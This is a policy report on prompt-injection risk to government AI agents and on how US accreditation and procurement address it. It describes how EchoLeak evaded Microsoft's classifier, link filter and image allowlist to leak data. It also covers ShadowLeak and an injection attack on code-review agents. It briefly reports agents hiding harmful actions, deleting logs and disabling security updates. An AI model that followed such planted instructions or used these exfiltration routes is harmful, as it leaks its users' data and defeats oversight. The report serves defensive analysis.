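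The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026, according to 商傳媒. WIRED's sources dated the incident only to earlier in the year, so the agent may have run on the US military's network before the ban, after it, or both. 凤凰网's headline, which refers to a banned AI running there for two months, therefore goes further than the evidence.

The contractor brought their own agent, which the Pentagon had not approved, and gave it a real employee's access, so careful permissions on GenAI.mil would not have helped. Network controls could have helped, for instance by blocking connections to unapproved AI services or by requiring a physical access card at each login, which an agent can't supply by itself.

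### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, and it can read any email or file its user can read.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with no malware attached. The employee doesn't need to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead Copilot to include an image in its answer, with sensitive details from those documents written into the image's web address. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker.

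Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The attack does require the victim to use Copilot and Copilot to retrieve the hostile email, but these conditions are easily met in an office where people ask for a summary of their inbox every morning.

The attack bypassed three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as a normal request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in one particular format. The software also blocked images from sites that were not on an approved list, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own systems. An agency that relies on such a list should therefore check whether any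 approved site forwards requests to other sites.

*EchoLeak*'s subtitle calls this the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Researchers carried it out against a real product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, saw it as less novel, an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the earlier attacks he describes, data leaked when someone clicked a link.

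#### Did anyone exploit it?

Microsoft deployed a full fix in May 2025, about four months after the researchers' report, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public database GCVE, includes an assessment from CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence (a different body from CAISI). On 14 June 2025 CISA recorded "none" under exploitation. It also judged that attackers could automate the attack and that a successful attack would have total technical impact.

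This is fairly good evidence that no large campaign took place. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it was in the best position to look. But it also had an interest in the answer, and customers had few ways to check it. CISA made its assessment three days after the public disclosure, so victims had little time to find and report an earlier theft.

Microsoft scored the severity of its own flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while NIST scored it 7.5 in its vulnerability database. Microsoft counted the attack as crossing a security boundary between systems and as giving the attacker some ability to alter data, and NIST counted neither. An agency that patches everything above 9 first would have prioritized the flaw under Microsoft's score but not under NIST's, though Microsoft made this fix itself and customers had nothing to install.

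#### Did it affect government versions?

Microsoft sells US government customers separate versions of its cloud. The Government Community Cloud (GCC) mainly serves civilian agencies and state and local governments. GCC High has stricter controls and serves many defence contractors, and the Pentagon has its own version at IL5. Copilot reached them at different times, according to dates collected by Licensing School, a guide to Microsoft's licences.

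| Government cloud | General release of Copilot | Timing relative to the EchoLeak fix of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | December 2024 | About five months before |
| Pentagon (IL5) | August 2025 | About three months after |
| GCC High | December 2025 | About seven months after |

Microsoft had said that the Pentagon and GCC High versions were still in development while it worked to meet security and compliance requirements, so they came out too late for the original flaw to affect them.

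It is unclear whether the attack would have worked in GCC. GCC customers could use Copilot throughout the months between the discovery and the fix, but the vulnerability entry lists the product only as Microsoft 365 Copilot, without distinguishing between clouds. The answer depends on details such as whether GCC's version of Teams offered the same forwarding service. Public bodies that used the commercial version, in any country, had the same flawed product as Microsoft's other customers.

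The later release dates don't protect those customers against the next flaw of this type. *New AI capabilities available for Government environments* (Carlson, 2025) explained that Microsoft launched Copilot for the Pentagon with web searches off by default and did not yet offer agents. Those limits are sensible, but EchoLeak arrived by email, and Copilot could summarise email at launch.

Microsoft has since relaxed some of the limits. By April 2026 it offered a data-analysis agent in all three government clouds and was introducing, first in GCC, a research agent that gathers material from across a user's work. GCC and GCC High customers could also connect Copilot to data from other companies' products, according to *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026). These connections are useful, but each one is another place where an outsider's text could reach the model.

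### Coding agents used for security review

In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, showed that using a coding agent to check open-source libraries for malicious code can put the reviewer's own computer at risk. Government software teams depend on such libraries, which are written by strangers and slow to check. AI companies advertise coding agents as a way to speed up the checking.

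Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now built an attack on agents that are asked to look for security problems in an untrusted codebase. The attack injects instructions into the material the agent reads. It worked on popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI and allowed remote code execution, meaning that an outsider could run commands on the machine where the agent was working. The products' existing safeguards did not stop it.

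Agents that do security review are particularly hard to protect from prompt injection because their task is to read files that may be hostile. An office can tell its email assistant to ignore messages from strangers, but a review agent can't skip suspicious files and still do its job. The agent also tends to run on a developer's computer, which may hold passwords and give access to the agency's own code. The contractor's agent in the Accenture case had that kind of access, so a hostile file in any library it read could have been as dangerous as the website.

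AI Now concludes that organisations should not use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It argues that developers can't fix the problem inside the model, for much the same reason David C gives. It also doubts that human oversight is enough, since developers in a hurry get tired of approval requests and come to trust the software too much. That matches the reports of agents damaging people's files, in which many users had turned on automatic approval.

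The demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible, but it supports only part of this advice. A single working exploit doesn't establish a success rate, so an agency can't tell whether the attack would work nearly every time or only after many attempts. It also doesn't show that every way of using an agent is unsafe, since designs such as CaMeL limit what a model can do after a successful injection.

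AI Now also gives a narrower rule that is more useful to buyers. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It extends this to agents whose output goes unchecked into automated systems or informs decisions about security and safety. The first part closely resembles the trifecta. An agency can act on it by running the review on a disposable machine with no passwords and no connection to the agency's network, so that an attacker who took over the machine would find little to steal.

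The part of AI Now's rule about decisions is much harder to comply with. Even on a disposable machine, hidden instructions could lead the agent to report that a malicious library is clean, and the agency would then install it on an important system. Under the rule, the agency should not base that decision on the agent's report. A more moderate policy would let the agent raise alarms but never give final approval, so a false "clean" result would bring the library no closer to approval than if nobody had run the agent. The drawback is that people would still have to do the ordinary checks.

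### Warnings and detections

The Center for Internet Security published an assessment for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments on 18 March 2026. The center judged that prompt injection is likely a growing threat to them and wrote that attackers are already testing it. The attackers' aims include stealing sensitive information, gaining and keeping access to systems, and disrupting the models.

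The Center attributes this to open-source reporting, meaning published accounts, which is weaker support than a case from a county's own logs. "Testing" is also a weaker claim than "using", and "likely" and "increasing" describe a direction without a starting point. The assessment is a reasonable basis for a state security chief to plan for prompt injection, but not to rank it above ransomware or stolen passwords.

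The Center has some financial interest here because it runs a threat-sharing service for these governments, the MS-ISAC, and has charged for membership since June 2025. But they can follow its recommendation to adopt a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI without buying anything. Such a policy would tell a contractor whether a personal coding agent is allowed, though it wouldn't block the agent from connecting.

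Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Such tools let people without much skill copy an attack that someone else worked out. Criminals who build them presumably expect to make money, so their first targets would be companies and individuals, but public bodies that pay benefits or refunds could also attract them.

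Counts of planted text give a better idea of how common attempts are. The study of 200,000 CVs that Nordqvist reported found hidden prompts in about 1% of them, or roughly 2,000. If applicants for government jobs behave the same way, an office that receives 500 applications should expect about five with hidden prompts. This rate is useful to a hiring manager, but it is a very poor guide to how often a foreign agency plants text in a ministry's email, because applicants have a different motive and take much smaller risks.

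A count of injections on the web or in email can also overstate the total number of attacks while understating the number that should worry a defence ministry most. A scanner will pick up security articles that quote an attack, researchers' test pages and jokes, and it may count a single text copied across a thousand pages as a thousand attacks. It will also miss a well-written attack that reads like ordinary business correspondence, which is how the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier. In email, it also matters whether the scanner counted messages before or after the spam filter, since an agent normally reads only what gets through.

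Many of the organisations able to scan that much material also sell protection against what they find. Their numbers may still be right, but a buyer should ask what they counted as an injection, how many pages or messages they searched, and whether anyone checked a sample by hand. Even a perfect count of injections wouldn't show how often an agent read the injected text and followed it, which matters most.

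### Why few reports need not mean few attacks

Suppose that each successful attack has a probability $q$ of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that all of $N$ successful attacks stay secret is

$$(1-q)^N.$$

If offices notice one successful injection in ten and disclose one in five of those they notice, then $q$, the share of successful attacks that become public, is 2%. At that rate, there is about a 36% chance that none of fifty successful attacks would become public. If $q$ were 50%, the chance that none of five would become public would be only about 3%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real value of $q$ for government agents, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

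Successful attacks can be nearly invisible to the user. The EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Agents in the Gray Swan competition also hid many of their harmful actions, and skewed summaries are even harder to notice.

Evidence of an attack may also be on another organization's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent find private data in the inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines and network might have seen nothing.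 Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no public evidence of victims.

Even when an office notices a theft, it may not connect the theft to the agent. An investigator who finds that someone used a stolen password will probably record the incident as password theft. If the office logged only the agent's final answers, it can't trace the theft back to a hostile email or web page.

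Victims have reasons to keep quiet. Triner told WIRED that contractors often face penalties for disclosing incidents, including the loss of government work, although he thought an incident like this one clearly needed to be reported. WIRED's sources said that Accenture did not initially tell the government and that its staff did not treat the matter as serious or urgent. It has not been established whether the company broke any reporting duty. Governments are often no more forthcoming. The Pentagon, for example, refused to comment, and an intelligence agency that discovers an attack may not want the attacker to know it has been discovered.

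Still, the small number of reports might partly reflect a small number of attacks. Few US states had agents in production by early 2026, and many of the agents on GenAI.mil seem to do little more than draft documents. Attackers also have easier ways to get into government systems. According to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny cites, the FBI found in early October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had failed to patch a vulnerability, which let the hacking group ShinyHunters access details of thousands of FBI employees. There is no confirmed connection between that breach and the Claude Code case. A group that can get personnel records through unpatched software has little need to learn prompt injection, at least until agencies fix their older security problems or give their agents access to something the group can't reach another way.

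## What security accreditation checks and what it leaves open

Nobody knows how often prompt injection succeeds against government agents, but officials still have to decide which agents may run. In the US federal government, they do this through an authorization to operate (ATO). The ATO process, which is older than language models, is good at limiting what a hijacked agent can reach but much worse at assessing how easily someone could hijack it.

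### How a system gets its authorization

A federal office that wants to put its hiring agent into service first categorizes the system by how much harm would result if someone leaked its information, altered it or made it unavailable. Leaked personnel records would be serious, altered candidate scores would be unfair and possibly unlawful, and an outage would only mean that staff had to read CVs themselves again.

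The category determines a starting list of security controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards ranging from door locks to encryption. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege. The office adds or drops controls to suit the system and records its reasons. Once the controls are in place, an assessor checks them by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests.

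The authorizing official reads the results and approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. Any remaining weakness goes into a plan with deadlines for fixing it. The office then monitors the system. Pentagon security teams, for instance, must scan their systems and review the controls at least once a year.

An official can reasonably grant an ATO to a system with known weaknesses if the work is important enough, so an ATO doesn't certify that the system is secure. But the official can only weigh weaknesses that someone has measured, and often no one has measured how vulnerable the system is to prompt injection.

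### FedRAMP and the impact levels

FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, lets the many agencies that buy the same service reuse one assessment. Under a 2022 law and a White House memorandum, the programme sets the processes agencies must follow when they assess, authorize and monitor these services (FedRAMP, 2025). An official at each agency still signs off on that agency's use of the service.

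The Pentagon builds its impact levels on FedRAMP. According to DoD (2025), the Pentagon's guide to cybersecurity risk in AI systems, a FedRAMP authorization counts as approval at IL2, which covers public information. To reach IL4, which covers non-public information including CUI, the provider must meet extra military controls. The Defense Information Systems Agency can then issue a provisional authorization, which the official responsible for each military use relies on when signing the ATO. The agents on GenAI.mil are at IL5, the next level up.

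This layering suits encryption or data-centre security, which is the same for every customer. It suits prompt injection less well, because a FedRAMP assessor sees the product with the vendor's settings, while much of the danger comes from the mailboxes, files and tools that an agency connects later.

FedRAMP began fast-tracking AI services in August 2025. GSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme, described the eligible products as "conversational AI engines designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers". FedRAMP prioritized OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise because it had the required business features, guaranteed data separation and protection, was on a government purchasing schedule, and had backing from the federal CIO Council and demand from more than five large agencies. OpenAI also planned to complete an authorization at the Low level by early November. None of these criteria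 concerns prompt injection. Data separation prevents customers from accessing one another's files, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from leaking files that its own user is entitled to open.

The fast track uses a newer assessment method called FedRAMP 20x, which is based on a set of "Key Security Indicators". FedRAMP (2026) reports that a pilot at the more demanding Moderate level drew 14 qualifying submissions and produced its first authorizations on 6 March 2026. Products that had won AI priority could take part. An agency that relies on one of these authorizations should check whether it covered agents, because agents can be added to a chat product quickly. GenAI.mil, for example, added Agent Designer three months after it opened.

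### Which existing controls limit injection

Several controls in the NIST catalogue would reduce the harm from a hostile CV, although they were written for other purposes. Every row of this table except the last comes from the DoD guide's priorities for deployed AI systems.

| Control | What it could do for the hiring agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Limit the agent to applications for one vacancy | Theft or distortion of those applications |
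| Information flow and boundary rules (AC-4, SC-7) | Block messages to unapproved addresses | Leaks through an approved site, as in EchoLeak |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Reject the wrong file type or an oversized file | Hostile instructions in ordinary prose |
| Output filtering (SI-15) | Stop a reply that contains identity numbers | A false summary that looks normal |
| Tainting (SI-20) | Reveal a theft through planted decoy records | The theft itself |
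| Audit records (AU controls) | Show what the agent read and which tools it called | Attacks, if the log omits the model's full input |

The controls in the first two rows are the most effective because ordinary software enforces them, as David C advises. Input validation helps less than its name suggests, since a CV is supposed to contain free text. Despite its name, tainting is unrelated to the source tracking in designs such as CaMeL.

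The Pentagon's guide puts oddly little emphasis on logging for AI systems in use. It lists about twenty audit controls among its priorities for development, but none among those for deployed systems. Penetration testing, in which a red team tries to break in, is also only on the development list. Deployed systems must still meet their ordinary baseline, which includes logging, so the difference is one of emphasis. It still matters, because an investigator tracing a skewed ranking to a hidden line in a CV needs the logs from the day the agent read it.

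### Assumptions that fail

*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that federal frameworks don't fit AI agents because the frameworks assume deterministic software, which carries out only predefined instructions. FDD, a Washington national security think tank, submitted the paper in response to a CAISI request for information.

Test results for such software stay valid. A database that refuses to show a clerk a restricted file today will refuse the next clerk with the same permissions tomorrow. But an agent that ignores malicious instructions in one CV may follow them if they are reworded, or if it processes the same CV again. An assessor who tries an attack only once therefore learns very little about whether the agent will resist it in use.

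Models also change far more often than the systems around them, so the DoD guide treats the two separately. The infrastructure that hosts the model needs an ATO, but "AI models do not need an ATO". A model instead goes through a lighter process called Assess Only, in which a team gathers evidence such as where the model came from, how its developer trained it, and the results of scans and tests, and adds it to the host system's file. Adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", but a change in risk should trigger one, and the authorizing official has the final say.

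Changing the model can greatly alter the risk without changing the network diagram. If an office replaced the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition with the least resistant, the attack success rate would rise seventeenfold, and the authorizing official would learn of it only if someone had run an injection test. The guide doesn't require one. It says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on what evidence is enough, and that authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance. Resistance to injection could count as performance or as security, and an office in a hurry has an incentive to classify it as performance.

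A short injection test on the agency's own agent at each model change would be better than requiring a full authorization for every new model. It would give the authorizing official more information and delay the upgrade less. Newer models usually resist attacks better, so a long wait for authorization could leave an agency using the weaker model.

Vulnerability scanning has a similar gap. Scanners look for known flaws listed in a public database. EchoLeak is listed because it was a specific flaw in one product, which Microsoft could fix. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in the documents it reads can't be patched this way, and scanners don't detect it because it isn't listed.

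FDD notes that SP 800-53 assumes a user can attribute each action to a particular actor, which becomes difficult when agents create other agents. If the hiring agent uses the officer's login, the log will wrongly record that the officer emailed the files. Giving each agent its own identity would fix this, but the log would still show only which agent acted, not whose text it was following.

The Pentagon's guide lists "Injection Attacks" as one of 23 threats to AI systems in use but doesn't define the term. An assessor could reasonably take it to mean SQL injection and not check for prompt injection. The mitigation for all 23 threats is one general paragraph about configuration, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Encryption protects a CV on its way to the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from following malicious instructions in the CV.

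### Whether a user-built agent gets its own review

Under the published rules, an agent that a staff member builds on an approved platform probably doesn't get its own authorization. The Pentagon's guide requires authorization for every AI system, but it came out eight months before Agent Designer and doesn't discuss agents. An agent on GenAI.mil is a set of instructions, data sources and permissions on a platform that already has an ATO. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense seems to have understood it this way, since they cited the IL5 authorization as evidence that the agents were rigorously controlled.

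Reviewing each agent would be impractical. At one hour per review, the first 103,000 agents would take about fifty staff-years, and nearly all of that time would be spent on low-risk ones.

*Mapping Prompt Engineering to DoD Cyber and AI Governance*, a playbook on the Pentagon's software site Code.mil, recommends treating prompts as "software configuration artifacts" subject to security controls and risk assessments. It also recommends including prompts and evidence of model behaviour in ATO packages and continuing to monitor for adversarial behaviour. By that logic, an agent's instructions are part of the platform's configuration, and someone should assess the risk when those instructions change. But a supply clerk who describes an agent in a chat window is unlikely to think of this as changing a military system's configuration.

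Sorting agents by what they can do would be more realistic. The platform could let anyone build an agent that drafts text from files its user supplies, but require a review before an agent reads a shared mailbox, sends anything outside the office or changes a record. The platform's software would have to enforce this, since the builder may not know that a new data source means the agent now needs review. Sharing an agent with a team can also widen its reach, unless it runs with the permissions of whoever is using it.

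The tools that users may attach need the same treatment. According to FDD, the security firm Koi analyzed ClawHub, an open marketplace for AI agent add-ons, and found that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons, or nearly 8%, were harmful. The harmful add-ons gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach. There is no sign that GenAI.mil users can install add-ons from ClawHub, but the figure is a strong argument for a fixed list of approved tools.

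### NIST's unfinished standards for agents

NIST has several projects that could fill these gaps. Their names have changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still use the old term, but both terms refer to the same technology in these documents.

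The most relevant project would produce control overlays, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls, control enhancements, and supplemental guidance". In practice, an overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53 for one type of system, so each office doesn't have to work out alone which ones matter for a hiring agent. NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together.

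Neither agent overlay exists yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both among its "proposed use cases". Only the overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts or scores things, has even an annotated outline, published in January. In March, FDD urged NIST to prioritize the agent overlays and publish interim controls for agencies that couldn't wait.

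CAISI's work is at an earlier stage. In a request for information on agent security, it warned that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", according to a summary by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. CAISI asked which risks are unique to agents, which defences work, and how organisations test, monitor and constrain agents in practice. It mentioned least privilege, patching and ways to undo an agent's actions. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, the month before replies were due.

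CAISI asked for evidence only about agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excluded chatbots and document-retrieval tools that don't act on their own. A tool that only summarises bids for a contracting officer is therefore out of scope, even though hidden text in one bid could skew the summary and lead the officer to choose the wrong bidder. Standards based on these replies may do more to address theft and sabotage than skewed summaries.

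Two publications from the autumn address smaller gaps. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI that focuses on agents and ways to reduce the harm, with comments open until 18 December. Agreed definitions would help with documents like the Pentagon's guide, where "injection" could mean several things, but they won't establish what attack success rate an official should accept.

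Guidance on incidents also has a gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, shutting the agent down and notifying the government. The practices cover significant actions that an agent takes without anyone's instruction, but not actions directed by "its operator or any adversarial source". The document therefore treats a successful prompt injection as an ordinary cyberattack. An investigator may not be able to tell which kind of incident occurred. In the Accenture case, nobody has shown whether the agent sent out credentials because of hostile text or on its own, so it is unclear whether the practices would apply.

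Outside the United States, the nearest equivalents are the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI and the European standard EN 304 223. The standards body ETSI developed the standard's baseline requirements for AI models and systems from the UK code. Both documents cover AI in general, whereas the NIST overlays would be specific to agents. Neither replaces an authorizing official's decision about a particular system, with its own mailbox and files.

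### The Five Eyes guidance

The fullest official treatment of agents so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote it. They include the Australian Signals Directorate and the two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The document groups the risks into five classes.

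| Risk class | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals its identity | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on and reaches the billing agent |
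| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates |
| Structural | A fault or attack spreads between connected agents and tools | A malicious tool feeds harmful instructions back to the agents |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused an error | Several agents together approve a wrong payment |

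Prompt injection doesn't have a class of its own. The agencies discuss it as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and again under behaviour, where they say it can "trick agents into executing unauthorised actions". The malicious tool in the structural class is another example. This arrangement makes sense because injection gives an attacker a way in, and weaknesses in the other classes determine how far the attacker gets. But an office that works through the classes one at a time may never ask how often its own agent follows hostile text.

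In another example, an organisation lets an agent install software patches and gives it broad permission to write to company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs. Checking the requester's permissions as well as the agent's would have prevented the deletion. The privilege-drop rule is based on the same idea.

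Many of the recommended controls run in ordinary software. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the system should refuse any agent that isn't on a trusted register. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and the system should check permission at every request rather than once at start-up. Agents should not be able to write to their own logs. People should approve actions that are costly to get wrong, such as sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The system's designers should decide which actions those are, because hostile text could easily manipulate an agent that decided for itself when to ask permission.

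Other recommendations rely on a model behaving well. The agencies advise a clear instruction hierarchy, filters for injected text, and a second agent to check new tasks against policy. They acknowledge that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks, and tests of these defences against adaptive attackers support this. The guidance lists weaker and stronger controls without ranking them. A small agency that can manage only a few should start with permissions, outbound limits and separate logs.

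The agencies are more pessimistic about testing. Existing methods can give different results after small changes in wording, their results vary by scenario, and they only partly reflect real use. The agencies write that these gaps make "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible". This is a serious problem for accreditation, which depends on an assessor being able to check whether controls work. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because an assessor can reliably confirm that a firewall blocks an agent's outbound traffic, even though nobody can yet validate the claim that a model will ignore hostile instructions.

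The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task needs doing at all. Organisations that go ahead should start small, extend an agent's access in stages, and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

### The advice and actual deployments

The US military had already gone beyond this advice when it came out. GenAI.mil's users were already building agents in large numbers on a platform that holds CUI. Many of those agents do low-risk work, but the advice covers only work that is both "low-risk and non-sensitive", and an agent that handles CUI is doing sensitive work even if its task is routine.

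The Army has more ambitious plans. In August 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) described Project Griffin, which aims to build agents that take in data from the Army's network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. By October, a task force at Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The team was still a plan, but defending a military network is not a low-risk task.

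Such agents would also read text that attackers write, because an intruder can choose the wording of the file names, web requests and email subject lines in network records. An agent that can block traffic could cut off a legitimate system if hostile text in those records misled it. An Army official who wanted help to avoid widening the attack surface warned of the general danger: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

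The sharpest conflict with the guidance is over approval. The six agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, but an automatic defence is useful mainly because it acts without waiting for approval. A compromise would be to let the agent act alone only when the action is easy to undo, such as isolating one laptop for ten minutes, and to require approval for anything larger.

Several things may explain the gap between advice and practice. The guidance isn't binding, and the NSA, which helped write it, is only one part of the Pentagon. The guidance is also unclear about whether agents may handle sensitive data. It recommends never giving agents "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data", which implies that narrow access could be acceptable. CISA's announcement repeats that recommendation but leaves out the guidance's line about low-risk and non-sensitive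 tasks, so an official who read only the announcement could conclude that a tightly limited agent may handle CUI.

The Pentagon is writing rules for particular uses of AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September, after Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies approved it. Rules for one kind of work are easier to write than a general standard for agents, but they don't cover other uses, such as a clerk's home-made email assistant.

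### Whether existing frameworks are enough

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue for keeping AI inside existing security frameworks because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and face many of the same threats. Agencies already have staff who understand access control, monitoring and incident response, and a separate process for AI could let an agent bypass the ordinary checks. The Accenture case partly supports this argument, because what WIRED's sources describe is mostly a breach of existing rules. Enforcing those rules would have kept the agent out, even without a standard for prompt injection.

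FDD also wants the frameworks as the starting point, but thinks they need work. It says NIST's secure-development guidance for generative AI covers the model but not how agencies deploy or operate agents, and that SP 800-53 lacks adequate protections for an agent's identity, its behaviour while running, and the origin of its components. It adds that the companion manual, which tells assessors how to test each control, has no procedures for agents. FDD wants federal penetration tests to include prompt injection, tool misuse and the poisoning of an agent's memory. It would require these tests at the first authorization and after significant changes to the model or its configuration.

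The two positions are closer than they look. The six agencies concede that standards are immature and that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents, and neither side proposes abolishing the ATO. The open question is what agencies should do until the missing tests and overlays are ready, and waiting has become riskier now that so many agents are already running.

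The current process is reasonable for an agent that reads only internal files and drafts text for someone who knows the subject. It is much less adequate for an agent that handles CUI, reads documents from outsiders and can send data out. The official who approves such an agent accepts the risk without a measured attack success rate, and the vendor may replace the model before the next annual review. CAISI could use its collection of attacks from the Gray Swan competition to test agents for agencies that lack their own red teams. FDD proposes something similar, a national testing service run with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

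FDD also recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory that doesn't depend on estimating how often attacks succeed. FDD writes that "most agentic failures are not model failures" but failures of authority, in which an agent had a permission it never should have had. The method is to identify outcomes that must not happen, trace the paths that lead to them and remove those paths. For the hiring agent, one such outcome is the release of every applicant's file. The office could prevent it by giving the agent no tool that opens more than one application at a time and no way to send attachments.

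FDD acknowledges that this works best for clearly defined scenarios. A ranking that favours the wrong candidate is harder to prevent by design, because the office wants the agent to rank candidates. The authorizing official would have to record that as a residual risk and require, as a condition of the ATO, that someone read a sample of the original CVs.

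## What governments require of suppliers

To learn how easily someone could hijack an agent, an agency needs access to the model, records of what the agent read, and warning when the model changes. The supplier usually controls all three, so the agency gets them only if its contract requires it. Procurement documents are good evidence of what a buyer can demand but not of what happens afterwards, since an agency may never use its rights.

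### The GSA clause

The White House budget office set general policy on buying AI in memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) and added terms on political neutrality for language models in M-26-04 (December 2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then wrote a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes the clause as building on M-25-22 and other policies that steer agencies towards AI made in the United States.

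GSA published the first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and a second in June. The final version took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. The clause explicitly covers AI agents, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

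The table compares the first and final versions with a US defence rule and a voluntary British code.

| Document | Prompt injection | Testing | Logs | Model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Not named | Agency may run its own tests on the live system | Summary of the agent's steps, with its sources | 30 days' notice of planned changes, plus a trial period for the new model |
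| GSA final clause | Could fall under "safety" | Agency may run automated tests | Agency owns the model's output, but not some system-level records | Seven days' notice of weakened safeguards, plus access to the new model |
| Defence incident rule (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Not named | No AI tests | Contractor preserves evidence for 90 days after reporting an incident | None |
| UK AI security code | Named | Before release and after major updates | Operators log system and user actions | Developers help operators assess changes |

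The right to run tests is the most useful part of the GSA clause for prompt injection. The government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could therefore plant hostile text in a set of invented CVs and see what its hiring agent does. The March draft also required the contractor to supply tools for running such tests, and let the government keep its test material secret, which would stop a supplier from training its model on the test. But agencies don't have to test for prompt injection, and those without a red team probably won't.

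The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. In both drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never tested for injection would have had nothing to report. An attack could also succeed within those seven days. If a public mailbox received 20 hostile emails in that time, each with an independent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 10% at the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition and 83% at the highest.

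An agency is better protected if it can try the new model before it loses the old one. The March draft set a trial period of 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones, though contractors only had to make a "reasonable effort" to provide it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the final clause's combination of notice, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer.

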